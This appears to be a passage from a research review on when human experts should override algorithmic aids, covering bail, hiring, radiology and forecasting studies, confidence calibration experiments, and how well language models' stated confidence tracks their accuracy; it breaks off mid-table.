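Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets's *Forecast value added in demand planning* combines about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies and also reports mixed results. Adjustments improved accuracy for just over half of products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward adjustments usually helped, especially when they were large.

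### Why experts override badly

Experts may override badly because they lack useful private information, misjudge how much weight to give the information they have, pursue goals other than the one the researchers measure, or feel confident when they are wrong. The table shows how well each study design separates these causes.

| Study | No useful private information | Wrong weight | Different goals | Misleading confidence |
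|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angelova and colleagues, bail | Unlikely for the better judges, possible for the rest | Some evidence for it | Partly ruled out | Not measured |
| Hoffman and colleagues, hiring | Cannot be ruled out | Cannot be ruled out | Cannot be ruled out | Not measured |
| Agarwal and colleagues, radiology | Ruled out by the benefit of clinical history | Measured directly | Largely separated from beliefs | Measured as a probability for each case |
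| Kesavan and colleagues, retail | Unlikely overall | Overrides add noise as well as information | Profit measured, merchants' own aims not | Not measured |

Angelova and colleagues did the most to test for different goals. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, which removes differences in leniency. The results were similar when they counted only violent rearrests, in case some judges cared mainly about those, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. When they split the cases by defendants' race, defendants' age and the severity of the charge, at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm in each group. A judge could still have aims that none of these checks would detect.

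When judges sentence people, they may consider more than the risk of another offence, so their goals are harder to set aside. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a tool in Virginia that would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it, but they systematically departed from it. If they did so because they considered youth a reason for leniency, measuring only reoffending would make a difference in values look like an error. The pattern in Kentucky is harder to defend, because judges there ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

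Judges may also consider the consequences for themselves. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that a lenient recommendation raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. The results fit the idea that judges are blamed less for a mistake if an algorithm recommended it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before an election, judges on the ballot became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their behavior returned to normal soon after the vote, and misconduct changed little. The judges probably did not learn anything new about defendants or lose confidence in their own judgment for only those few weeks.

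In three of the four settings, researchers don't yet know whether misleading confidence causes bad overrides. The bail results could mean that judges overrode the algorithm when they felt sure, and that this feeling was a poor guide. But the results would look much the same if judges had doubts and detained people anyway because they feared bad publicity. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to ask judges, before showing them the recommendation, how likely each defendant was to commit misconduct.

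### Whether experts should override at all

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that people are bad at deciding whether and how to override algorithms, and that their discretion does not improve outcomes. The average results for bail judges and hiring managers support this view. But barring everyone from overriding would lose the contributions of the better judges and of merchants who know a new product. The paper also cites an exception from child welfare, where staff in Allegheny County overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

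Some errors are so obvious that correcting them takes little expertise. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, recall an automatic pricing system that priced a textbook at $23 million, and another failure that left thousands of products on sale for a penny. Because such failures are rare, preventing them raises a person's average accuracy only slightly.

A firm can also limit overrides to cases in which the expert is likely to add something. *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing* tested pricing at an aluminium retailer with a model trained on each salesperson's past decisions. Using the model for most sales, but letting the salesperson set the price when the model lacked important information, did better than relying on either alone. In the spare-parts experiment, letting merchants override forecasts only for the 30 percent of products with the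 highest margins would have increased the gain by about 7 percent. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because those products were chosen after the results were known.

Choosing who may override is harder. A court would need many cases per judge to identify those who beat the algorithm, and it would face the selective-labels problem each time it checked. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which facts to consider, or giving the algorithm the information that the better judges use. The second option would probably make the algorithm more accurate, but leave those judges with less to add.

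## Whether miscalibrated self-confidence causes harmful overrides

People who overestimate their own judgment have a reason to override a better aid, but it is hard to establish how many harmful overrides this explains, because self-confidence also varies with skill, luck and experience of the aid. Some researchers have compared people who already differ in self-confidence, while others have tried to change people's self-confidence to see whether their decisions change too.

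### People who overestimate themselves

In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logic questions with four options each. Participants chose an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and then made a final choice. The AI was right on four of every six questions. After the first six, participants estimated how many they had got right with the AI's help, and the researchers grouped them by how this estimate compared with their real score.

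| | Underestimated | Accurate | Overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Gave up a wrong answer for correct advice | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 67% | 41% | 27% |

The 101 people who overestimated themselves followed the AI less often when they disagreed with it, as one would expect if overconfidence leads people to override. But overconfidence alone should also make people keep their right answers, and the last row shows that the overestimators usually gave these up when the AI was wrong. That figure is rough, since nobody saw more than two wrong recommendations in the first six questions.

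The way He and colleagues grouped participants may explain the whole pattern. Suppose everyone had a 60 percent chance of getting each question right and everyone guessed that they had got four out of six. Those who got five or six right would count as underestimators, with an average accuracy of 87 percent, and those who got three or fewer would count as overestimators, with an average of 42 percent. Luck alone would produce a wider gap than the one they found, even though everyone in this example has the same skill and self-confidence.

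Cause and effect may also be reversed. The AI was usually right, so people who rejected its advice tended to get lower scores, which made them more likely to count as overestimators. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure self-confidence before the aid appears and compare it with performance on questions other than those answered with the aid.

The first of three studies in *Are You Really Sure?* measured confidence before each AI recommendation. Its 94 participants predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants whose stated confidence was further from their accuracy ended up wrong more often, both when the AI was right (a correlation of 0.40) and when it was wrong (0.34). The second correlation is unexpected because most people are overconfident at this task, and overconfidence should protect them against bad advice by making them keep their own answers.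 A simpler explanation for both correlations is that people who were poor at predicting incomes made more mistakes of both kinds and also had more room to be overconfident.

Chong and colleagues (2022) studied people who chose chess moves with help from an AI, and found that self-confidence predicted acceptance of the AI's suggestions better than confidence in the AI did. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, by contrast, self-confidence did not predict how people used the aid. Even a strong relationship between self-confidence and rejecting advice would not show that self-confidence does harm, since a good chess player should reject more suggestions than a bad one.

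### Training and feedback

He and colleagues gave about half of their participants a tutorial between two sets of six questions. The tutorial had four more questions, with feedback that gave the correct answer and explained why any wrong choice was wrong. The other participants answered the same four questions without feedback.

Among the 87 people who had misjudged their first score and then took the tutorial, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Overestimators' accuracy rose slightly, from 46 to 51 percent, and they seemed to choose better when they disagreed with the AI. They gave up wrong answers for correct advice more often (36 percent of the time instead of 24) and also kept right answers more often when the advice was wrong (52 percent instead of 29). None of these gains was significant after correction for multiple tests. Underestimators' accuracy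 fell from 73 to 55 percent.

He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial helped the first group and harmed the second, perhaps by making underestimators overconfident. But people chosen for unusually low or high scores tend to score closer to the average next time, with or without a tutorial. The two groups started 27 points apart and finished 4 points apart, much as one would expect if luck had created most of the original gap. A fairer test is to compare everyone randomly assigned to take the tutorial with everyone who was not, and the researchers found no significant difference between them in accuracy or in how they used the AI.

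They also report a correlation of −0.77 between changes in overestimators' self-assessment and changes in their accuracy. This isn't strong evidence that better self-knowledge improves decisions, because self-assessment here means estimated score minus actual score. If a person's estimate stays the same and her score rises by one, her self-assessment automatically falls by one.

*Are You Really Sure?* tested three ways of calibrating people's confidence, with 241 participants who predicted incomes without an AI. One group had to explain why each prediction might be wrong before rating their confidence in it. Another could bet up to 10 coins on each prediction, with 200 coins worth a dollar. A third first made 20 practice predictions, was told after each one whether it was right and whether their confidence was too high or too low, and then saw a chart of their accuracy at each level of confidence.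 Confidence matched accuracy more closely in the explaining and feedback groups than in a control group, but not in the betting group. All three groups also predicted incomes more accurately than the control group did. The control group rated their own confidence as more appropriate than the explaining and feedback groups rated theirs, although it was actually less appropriate.

The third study used the feedback method with an AI that was right on 15 of 20 profiles. Of the 117 participants, 57 had the feedback session first and 60 did not. The feedback group was better calibrated and overrode fewer correct recommendations. The AI displayed its confidence in each recommendation, and when participants in the feedback group disagreed with it, they more often chose the answer of whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. However, they were no more likely than the other group to switch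 to the AI's answer, and no more accurate in those disagreements.

The feedback group's greater skill at the task explains the apparent contradiction. Its members got 78 percent right before they saw the AI's answer, and people who are right more often have fewer wrong answers to defend. Suppose a person keeps her own answer in 73 percent of disagreements, about the rate in the feedback group. If she gets 70 percent of the profiles that the AI gets right correct on her own, she will override 22 percent of the AI's correct recommendations. If practice raises her accuracy on those profiles to 78 percent, she will override 16 percent, even if she is just as stubborn and no better at choosing when to give way.

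The feedback reduced harmful overrides, but probably mainly because people learned how to predict incomes. The control group had no comparable practice. To isolate the effect of confidence, the researchers would have needed a group that practised with the correct answers but received no feedback about confidence.

Cau and Spano adapted the same feedback method for two studies published in 2025. The 128 people in the first study predicted incomes with an average accuracy of 61 percent. Cau and Spano called people well calibrated if their average confidence was within 5 points of their accuracy. This band is narrow for 20 answers, because a person who always said "60 percent" and had a 60 percent chance of being right would fall outside it about half the time. But chance should push people out of the band in both directions, and 116 people were overconfident while only one was underconfident,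 so most of the overconfidence was probably real.

In the second study, 159 people received feedback on 20 predictions and then made 20 more. One group worked alone, one answered before seeing an AI's recommendation, and one had a personalised aid. For overconfident people who were less accurate than the AI, this aid showed its more confident recommendations before they answered, on the theory that people stay close to the first answer they see. Cau and Spano wanted this change in timing to reduce overriding even if people remained overconfident.

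People who worked alone became neither more accurate nor better calibrated after the feedback. Both kinds of AI assistance raised accuracy, but Cau and Spano attribute this to excessive agreement with the AI, not to better judgments about when to accept its advice. By their account, people overrode the AI less often but no more selectively. Everyone in the study received the feedback, so the results can't show whether it affected how people used the AI.

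### Explanations that lower experts' confidence

The experiments in *Knowing (not) to know* provide better evidence that confidence affects decisions, although they are about delegation. Before deciding which apartments to price themselves, some of the 149 estate agents saw charts of how the AI's price estimates depended on features such as living space and year of construction. They also saw how these features contributed to its estimates for three example apartments. The researchers expected agents to doubt themselves if the AI relied on features they had overlooked.

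| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Expected own accuracy | 54% | 44% |
| Actual own accuracy | 11% | 14% |
| Expected accuracy of the AI | 64% | 69% |
| Apartments handed over | 41% | 54% |
| Average error on apartments kept | €478,000 | €290,000 |
| Average error on all apartments | €335,000 | €184,000 |

Actual accuracy and expectations of the AI did not differ significantly, so the clearest change in belief was that agents thought less of their own ability. They also delegated more apartments. If the average errors on kept and delegated apartments had stayed the same, this increase would have reduced the overall error to about €290,000. The error fell to €184,000, which suggests that most of the improvement came from which apartments agents delegated.

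The researchers checked whether the agents had learned to price apartments better. Each agent decided about one apartment before seeing its details, so the details could not affect the choice. Explanations did not change the size of agents' errors on the apartments they kept in this way, so learning is an unlikely cause.

Without explanations, agents' errors were about €139,000 larger on apartments they kept after seeing the details than on those they kept without seeing them, although the evidence for this difference is weak. With explanations, their errors were about €35,000 smaller on the apartments whose details they had seen. Explanations may therefore have done more to stop agents from keeping the wrong apartments than to help them find the right ones. Much of the increase in delegation involved apartments in Munich and Berlin, which could happen if agents decided to leave those two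 cities to the AI without any sense of which of their individual estimates were wrong.

The researchers estimate that better calibration accounts for 23 percent of the increase in delegation and 38 percent of the reduction in error on the apartments agents kept. The second estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 21 percent to more than 100. Explanations also raised agents' trust in the AI. By a similar analysis, this increase in trust accounts for 31 percent of the increase in delegation but none of the improvement in selection. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, so dividing their effect between confidence and trust requires assumptions that the experiment cannot test.

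After exclusions, the second experiment included 152 people who worked in finance or insurance. For each of 30 loans, half of which had ended in default, they reported their confidence and decided whether to assess the loan themselves or hand it to an AI. An earlier group had shown which loans people could judge without help.

| | Loans people judged well | Loans people judged badly |
|---|---|---|
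| Accuracy in the earlier group | 81% | 46% |
| Confidence without explanations | 69.8% | 67.5% |
| Confidence with explanations | 66.2% | 61.0% |

Explanations lowered confidence more for loans that people judged badly than for loans they judged well, so the confidence gap grew from 2.3 to 5.2 points. This was a small improvement compared with the 34-point gap in accuracy. Confidence in the loans that people judged well was already too low, and explanations lowered it further. Delegation rose significantly only for the loans that people judged badly. The researchers grouped loans by how well other people had judged them, so these figures do not show whether participants were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

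Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 66.0 percent, while the share of loans handed over to the AI rose from 53.5 to 59.1 percent. The AI was right on fewer than 70 percent of loans and unaided people on about 56 percent, so handing over another 5.6 percent of loans at random would have added less than one point. Most of the gain must have come from better choices about which loans to hand over, unless it was partly chance (p = 0.042).

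Confidence fell only among participants who did not think the AI's approach closely resembled their own. Among those who did, confidence hardly changed, apart from a slight rise for the loans that people judged well. The researchers did not assign people to agree or disagree with the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. If the result holds, explanations will do little to reduce the confidence of an overconfident expert whose reasoning resembles the AI's. The method also depends on a good AI. An expert who lost confidence because a badly trained model relied on meaningless patterns would be worse off.

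### Other reasons for rejecting a better aid

Mary Dzindolet and colleagues found in visual detection experiments that people tended to rely on themselves instead of an aid. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2007) distinguish two reasons people don't use a better aid. They make an appraisal error when they misjudge whether they or the aid is more accurate, and an intent error when they know the aid is more accurate but still don't use it. Overconfidence can cause only appraisal errors, so correcting it will not help people who are making intent errors.

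The estate agents seem to have made both kinds. Even those who saw explanations kept 46 percent of the apartments, although they expected the AI's accuracy to be 25 points higher than their own. Some may have had reasons to think that a particular apartment suited them, but given that gap, they probably did not think they were the better judge of nearly half. The rewards may also have encouraged some to gamble on their own judgment, because only the ten agents with the most accurate predictions received a €50 bonus.

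In the loan experiment, participants rated their own chance of being right and the AI's for every loan. Researchers could therefore count how often people kept their own answer when they thought the AI was more likely to be right. Those cases would be intent errors, and lowering people's self-confidence would not prevent them.

Dislike of algorithms' mistakes is another possible cause. He and colleagues cite research by Dietvorst and others in which people lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. They suggest this may be why underestimators did worse after the tutorial, in which the AI was wrong on two of the four questions. Their data give this little support. Underestimators switched to the AI's answer about as often after the tutorial as before (48 and 47 percent of disagreements), and average trust among people who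 took the tutorial hardly changed. Seeing the AI make mistakes also can't explain why the estate agents kept so many apartments, because the agents did not learn how accurate the AI was until the end.

A person may also override an aid because she gives too little weight to evidence against her own view, even if she judges her general ability accurately. Cau and Spano measured this with a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking, the tendency to weigh new evidence against a favoured belief. In their first study, high and low scorers were about equally well calibrated. In their second study, high scorers were more accurate, agreed with the AI more often and overrode fewer of its correct recommendations. Willingness to reconsider may therefore affect overriding separately from miscalibration, although the two results come from different groups of people.

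Participants in these experiments bear little responsibility for the outcome. *Are You Really Sure?* used income prediction partly because the stakes are low and concerns about responsibility should have little influence. That makes confidence easier to study, but the results are weak evidence of how a doctor who could be sued or a judge who could lose an election would act. The bail judges' behaviour before elections suggests that such pressures matter.

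### How much miscalibration explains

The evidence that miscalibration causes harmful overrides is strongest for experts who greatly overestimate themselves, work with a much better aid and get no feedback on their performance. When the estate agents became less overconfident, their error fell by almost half. Some of that improvement probably came from the change in confidence, but it is unclear how much. Even with explanations, they did worse than the AI alone.

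There is much less evidence that miscalibration causes people to override a recommendation they have already seen. The feedback study in *Are You Really Sure?* comes closest to testing this. When people disagreed with the AI, feedback made them more likely to choose the more confident answer, but it did not clearly change how often they switched to the AI's answer or ended up right. The study could easily have missed a modest improvement. If people and the AI made unrelated errors, each person in the feedback group would have disagreed with the AI about 7 times in 20, giving roughly 400 disagreements in that group. With that many, the study could have failed to detect a difference of 6 or 7 percentage points between the groups in how often people ended up right.

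The feedback may also have concerned the wrong cases, because it compared people's confidence with their accuracy over all their predictions, not just those on which they disagreed with the AI. The inspector with the 80 percent aid is right on 70 percent of all parts but on only 37 percent of the disputed ones. Feedback that brought her confidence to 70 percent would make her well calibrated overall, but she could still keep making all her harmful overrides. To test whether miscalibration causes harmful overrides, researchers could give everyone the same practice and then tell a randomly chosen half how often they had been right when the aid disagreed.

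## Comparing one's own confidence with the aid's

Many aids display a confidence score with each recommendation. A person who disagrees with such an aid can follow whichever of the two is more confident, as people who had received confidence feedback in *Are You Really Sure?* tended to do. The earlier odds for a disagreement with an 80 percent aid extend to any aid. If her answer has a probability p of being right and the aid's has a probability a:

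odds that she is right = p(1 − a) to a(1 − p)

These odds favour her whenever p is greater than a. Without confidence scores, the inspector had to use an 80 percent threshold for every part. With them, she can use a lower threshold when the aid's score is low and a higher one when it is high.

A person deciding whether to override an aid can compare her stated confidence with the aid's, but she doesn't know the actual probability that either answer is right. The more confident answer is reliably the better one only if her confidence and the aid's both tend to be higher when their answers are right, and if a given confidence level corresponds to about the same accuracy for both.

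### Confidence on different scales

Suppose the inspector is overconfident and the aid is cautious. Each is more confident about one half of the parts than about the other, and which parts the inspector is more confident about is unrelated to which parts the aid is more confident about.

| | Stated confidence | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector, surer half | 95% | 80% |
| Inspector, less sure half | 80% | 60% |
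| Aid, surer half | 75% | 95% |
| Aid, less sure half | 60% | 65% |

Both the inspector and the aid tend to give higher confidence ratings when they are right than when they are wrong, with ROC areas of 0.62 for her and 0.73 for the aid. But her lowest rating is above the aid's highest, so the rule selects her answer whenever they disagree, and she gets 70 percent of parts right, the same as she would alone. When they disagree and her rating is 80 percent and the aid's is 75, the rule selects her answer even though it has only a 7 percent chance of being right. If both ratings matched actual accuracy, the rule would select the aid's answer in every disagreement except when the aid's confidence was low and hers was high, and about 84 percent of final answers would be right.

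A common correction is to standardise confidence, so that each rating shows how far it is above or below the rater's own average. If the inspector and the aid did this and tossed a coin when they tied, they would get 81 percent right. That is less than 84 percent because standardising treats them as equally accurate. *Does interaction matter?* found a similar trade-off in pairs of people. Standardising helped when the weaker partner had more than about 60 percent of the stronger one's sensitivity, and did slight harm when the gap was wider.

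People also have trouble comparing their confidence with one another's. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* notes that the same number or phrase can express very different degrees of uncertainty in different people. Partners can partly solve this by talking. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* cites work by Fusaroli and colleagues in which pairs came to use similar language for confidence, and those whose language matched more closely gained more accuracy. An aid with a fixed scale can't adapt in this way, so the person has to learn what its figures mean.

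Software can also combine the two answers instead of choosing one. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) does this with a regression that weights each teammate's answer by that teammate's confidence. The method worked well for classifying noisy images and forecasting the results of neuroscience studies, but it still requires confidence that rises with accuracy and teammates who make different mistakes.

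### Origins in pairs of people

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, studied what two people gain by telling each other how sure they are. Both partners briefly saw two displays of striped patches and had to say which display contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. They answered separately, and if they disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer. The researchers estimated each person's sensitivity (s) from how sharply their answers changed with the contrast, and did the same for the joint answers. They compared four accounts of what the partners use:

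| What the partners use | Joint sensitivity | If s is 1 and 1 | If s is 1 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, with a coin toss | (s₁ + s₂) / 2 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Answers, and feedback on who is better | the larger of s₁ and s₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Confidence in each answer | (s₁ + s₂) / √2 | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| What each saw and how reliable it was | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.41 | 1.04 |

Only the confidence account fitted all the results. In the first experiment, 15 pairs whose members had similar sensitivity did significantly better together than their better member did alone. In the second, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one partner's display on some trials. The pairs then gained nothing on average, and most did worse than the stronger partner alone when the weaker partner had less than 40 percent of the stronger partner's sensitivity. The formula predicts this limit, since (s₁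 + s₂) / √2 is greater than the larger sensitivity only if the smaller is at least 41 percent of it.

In two further experiments, partners who could exchange only their answers gained nothing, even though they learned the correct answer each time. Partners who could talk but never learned the correct answer still gained.

The loss in unequal pairs looks like another mismatch of scales. The confidence formula follows if each partner reports how strong the evidence seems relative to their own visual noise, and the pair gives both reports equal weight. Someone with a blurred view can then sound as confident as someone with a clear one. If both partners stated their true chances of being right and their errors were unrelated, a pair that followed the surer partner would do at least as well as its better partner. Bahrami and colleagues' participants could not correct for the noise because they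 did not know about it. An inspector who knows her aid's accuracy has an advantage over them.

Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, found that combining two people's answers can improve accuracy even if they never talk. People did the contrast task alone and rated their confidence. Koriat then grouped them into virtual pairs, standardised their ratings and took the more confident answer to each item, a procedure he called maximum-confidence slating. The 19 pairs got 69.9 percent right, compared with 67.8 percent for their better members. *Joint Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation* (2025) likewise reports that taking the more confident answer was more accurate than relying on the better member, across 3,160 virtual pairs. Eighty people can form 3,160 different pairs, so the same individuals probably appear many times, which would make the result look more certain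 than it is.

Koriat also included items that most people get wrong. Participants judged which of two irregular lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger.

| Items | Better member | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines, most people right | 81.6% | 85.0% | 77.1% |
| Lines, most people wrong | 25.0% | 17.1% | 34.2% |
| Shapes, most people right | 83.3% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
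| Shapes, most people wrong | 28.1% | 22.5% | 29.7% |

Koriat proposes that people reach an answer by sampling considerations that most people share, and feel more confident the more these considerations agree. People are therefore more confident in popular answers, which are usually right. But when two people disagree about whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong, because the popular answer is Sydney.

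*How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* found the same reversal in medical experts who diagnosed a case twice and gave opposite answers. Taking the more confident diagnosis raised accuracy on cases that most experts get right and lowered it on the others. Ralph Hertwig, quoted in The Psychologist, asked whether anyone could recognise the misleading problems in advance.

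An aid could help with such problems if different things mislead it than mislead people. When Koriat compared two people's answers to items that most people got right, the more confident answers were right 6.6 percentage points more often than the less confident ones. The gap was 2.7 points when he compared one person's answers from two sessions, which tended to contain the same mistakes. An aid trained to imitate human judgments may be more like a second session than a second person.

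### When a less accurate AI helps more

Li and Steyvers modelled the comparison between a person and an AI. They describe the AI's confidence, expressed as log odds, by two equally wide bell curves, as in the example of Eva and Frank. If d is the distance between the curves, the ROC area is Φ(d/√2). In the simplest version, the person is equally confident about every case, and her confidence matches her accuracy, h. She knows how often the AI is right at each level of confidence and follows it whenever that figure is at least h. If A is the AI's overall accuracy:

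joint accuracy = h × [A × Φ(r) + (1 − A) × Φ(r + d)] + A × [1 − Φ(r)]

r = [logit(h) − logit(A)] / d − d/2

logit(x) is the natural logarithm of the odds, x / (1 − x). The first square bracket is the share of cases in which she keeps her own answer because the AI's confidence is too low. The last term is the share of cases in which she follows the AI and it is right.

A less accurate AI can lead to better decisions than a more accurate one if its confidence scores better distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. Li and Steyvers call this an inversion. It can happen only if the person is more accurate than the AI on the cases where the AI is unsure. A person who is only guessing should always follow the AI, so the more accurate AI is the better choice for them, however poor its confidence scores.

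They tested this with 110 people, who watched three-second animations and judged which of four colours of dots was most common. Each person worked with one of five AIs. On each of 100 trials, participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the AI's answer and confidence rating, could revise their own, and then learned the correct answer. They were right 55 percent of the time before seeing the AI's answer. The predictions in the table come from putting that 55 percent into the formula.

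| AI's accuracy | AI's ROC area | Predicted joint accuracy | Observed joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

People with the last AI did significantly better than people with any of the first three, although that AI was 11 points less accurate. Among the AIs with equal accuracy, better discrimination raised joint accuracy by 11 points, compared with a predicted 16. The real shortfall may be larger, because the formula leaves out any information in participants' own confidence.

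The conditions favoured an inversion because the AI's confidence almost always showed whether it was right (ROC area 0.99), and the feedback gave people a chance to learn what its scores meant. The related paper *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* applied the framework to real image-classification data and found that better sensitivity in either the person or the AI can improve joint decisions.

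### Telling people how informative the scores are

Someone new to an aid can't know whether its confidence is a good guide to when it is right. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive sensitivity*, therefore argue that an AI should report its long-run metacognitive sensitivity as well as its accuracy and its confidence in each answer. They present no new data and draw mainly on studies of human pairs. In one of these studies, Pescetelli and colleagues found that pairs with higher average metacognitive sensitivity gained more from working together.

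Lee and colleagues' main example is a doctor who reads prostate scans with an AI of similar accuracy and has to decide whose diagnosis to follow. They suggest displaying the AI's metacognitive sensitivity on a scale like a thermometer, or spending 5 to 10 minutes showing people one AI with high sensitivity and one with low. They leave open whether the AI or a separate system should do the monitoring.

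A single rating would show the doctor how seriously to take a change in the AI's confidence, but not when to override the AI. The inspector with the cautious aid could know that its ROC area is 0.73 without knowing that it is right 95 percent of the time when it reports 75 percent confidence. A short table of the aid's accuracy at each level of confidence would give her both pieces of information.

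Lee and colleagues also suggest that people may find metacognitive efficiency easier to interpret, because its ideal value is 1. But an aid with an efficiency of 1 can still have low sensitivity, just like the inspector with poor eyesight.

*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence tends to move toward the AI's. A person should therefore decide how confident she is before looking at the aid's score, even if she has good information about the aid.

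### What the aid's confidence can and cannot repair

An aid's confidence can help a person whose own confidence is uninformative. Suppose the inspector is right on 70 percent of parts but can't tell which ones. Her aid is right on 95 percent of the half where its confidence is high and 65 percent of the other half, and its confidence scores now match those accuracy rates. If she treats each of her answers as 70 percent likely to be right, she follows the aid on the first half and herself on the second. She then gets 82.5 percent of parts right, compared with 80 percent for the aid alone.

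The comparison fails if her confidence varies for reasons unrelated to her accuracy. Suppose she feels 99 percent sure about a random half of the parts and 55 percent sure about the rest. She then keeps her own answer on the first half, where she is right 70 percent of the time, and follows the aid on the second, where it is right 80 percent of the time. Her overall accuracy drops to 75 percent, although the aid's scores are as good as before. She would do better to use her average accuracy instead of her confidence every time, but she has no reason to do that unless she knows that her confidence is uninformative.

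Some people seem to be in this position. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, people had an average meta-d′ of 0.09 with guidance from a human and 0.13 with guidance from an AI. An ideal observer with those values would be right only 52 or 53 percent of the time. Confidence can also be informative in one setting but not another. *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* reports that family doctors' confidence rose with their accuracy on written cases, but not when actors played the patients.

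A person can also use the aid's confidence to decide where to look harder. Suppose a close inspection raises an inspector's accuracy from 70 to 85 percent, but she has time to inspect only half of the parts. If she chooses them at random and follows the aid on the rest, she gets 82.5 percent right. If she instead inspects the parts the aid is unsure about, she gets 90 percent right. This works only if a closer look gives her new information, because staring longer at the same blurred picture may just make her more confident. Li and Steyvers similarly suggest consulting another person or AI when the first AI is unsure.

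### Confidence in language models

How far this applies to language models depends on how well their stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. The separation varies with the model, the subject and how researchers ask for confidence, and stated confidence is mostly too high.

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, gave 33 models up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions each from MMLU, a widely used test of academic and professional knowledge, and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100. ROC areas ranged from 0.50 for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to 0.81 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The average was 0.75 on applied and professional subjects and about 0.66 on natural science and formal reasoning. A model's overall area can hide larger differences between subjects. Google's Gemini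 2.5 Pro had an area of 0.71 overall, but 0.89 on applied subjects and 0.49 on natural science.

The area can rise because a model becomes less confident in its errors or because it stops making many of them. Between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, the area rose from 0.71 to 0.80. On questions that the older model got wrong with high confidence and the newer one still got wrong, average confidence fell from 89 to 81. Google's Gemma models improved from 0.57 to 0.77 between two versions mainly because the newer one stopped making many of the old errors, but its average confidence in its new errors was still 91 percent. Lower confidence in errors is more useful to a person looking for errors to override than the kind of improvement seen in Gemma.

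When a model is very accurate, even a person with good discrimination can add little to its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 95.1 percent of the questions correctly. By Li and Steyvers' formula, working with a person who is right 70 percent of the time could raise the combined accuracy to only about 95.3 percent, and working with one who is right 90 percent of the time could raise it to just over 96 percent.

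*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports areas under the ROC curve from 0.64 for GPT-5 nano to 0.92 for GPT-5, but each model answered only 108 questions. One model made no errors, so its area could not be calculated. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), training improved discrimination in three smaller models, raising the area to about 0.75.

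The form of the question also matters. Cacioli also had results for 20 of the models from a test in which they kept or withdrew each answer. The rank correlation between the two sets of ROC areas was zero, so good discrimination in one format is a poor guide to discrimination in the other.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether the more confident of two models is more likely to be right. They asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, then compared the replies with the models' performance. When one model said yes and another said no, the model that said yes was hardly more likely to succeed, and that small advantage disappeared after they adjusted for differences in overall accuracy. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes.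 These yes-or-no forecasts are cruder than a confidence rating for a finished answer, and the study did not compare models with people. But it suggests that a person who consults two models should not simply believe the more confident one.

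## How an AI's stated confidence changes people's own

Choosing between one's own answer and the aid's by which is more confident helps only if the two confidence ratings are separate evidence. People who make decisions together often come to express similar levels of confidence, which psychologists call confidence alignment. *As Confidence Aligns* tested whether people's confidence also converges on an AI's.

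The 270 participants predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts such as age, occupation and weekly working hours. They made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 more alone, with new profiles each time. They used a slider to give each answer and a confidence rating from 51 to 100 percent. The AI was right on 32 of its 40 profiles, and its confidence averaged 80.4 percent. Participants working alone were right about 64 percent of the time.

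During the 40 predictions with the AI, participants gave their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's. A third of the participants could then revise their answer, using the AI as an adviser. For another third, the computer adopted whichever answer came with more confidence. The rest only observed the AI's answer, which was always the final decision. Half of the participants in each group learned after every prediction whether they had been right.

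The researchers measured the gap between each participant's average confidence and the AI's 80.4 percent. On average, this gap shrank when the AI was introduced and stayed smaller after it was removed. The table shows how much the gap had shrunk since the first 40 predictions, in standard deviations.

| | With the AI | After the AI had gone |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 0.53 | 0.41 |
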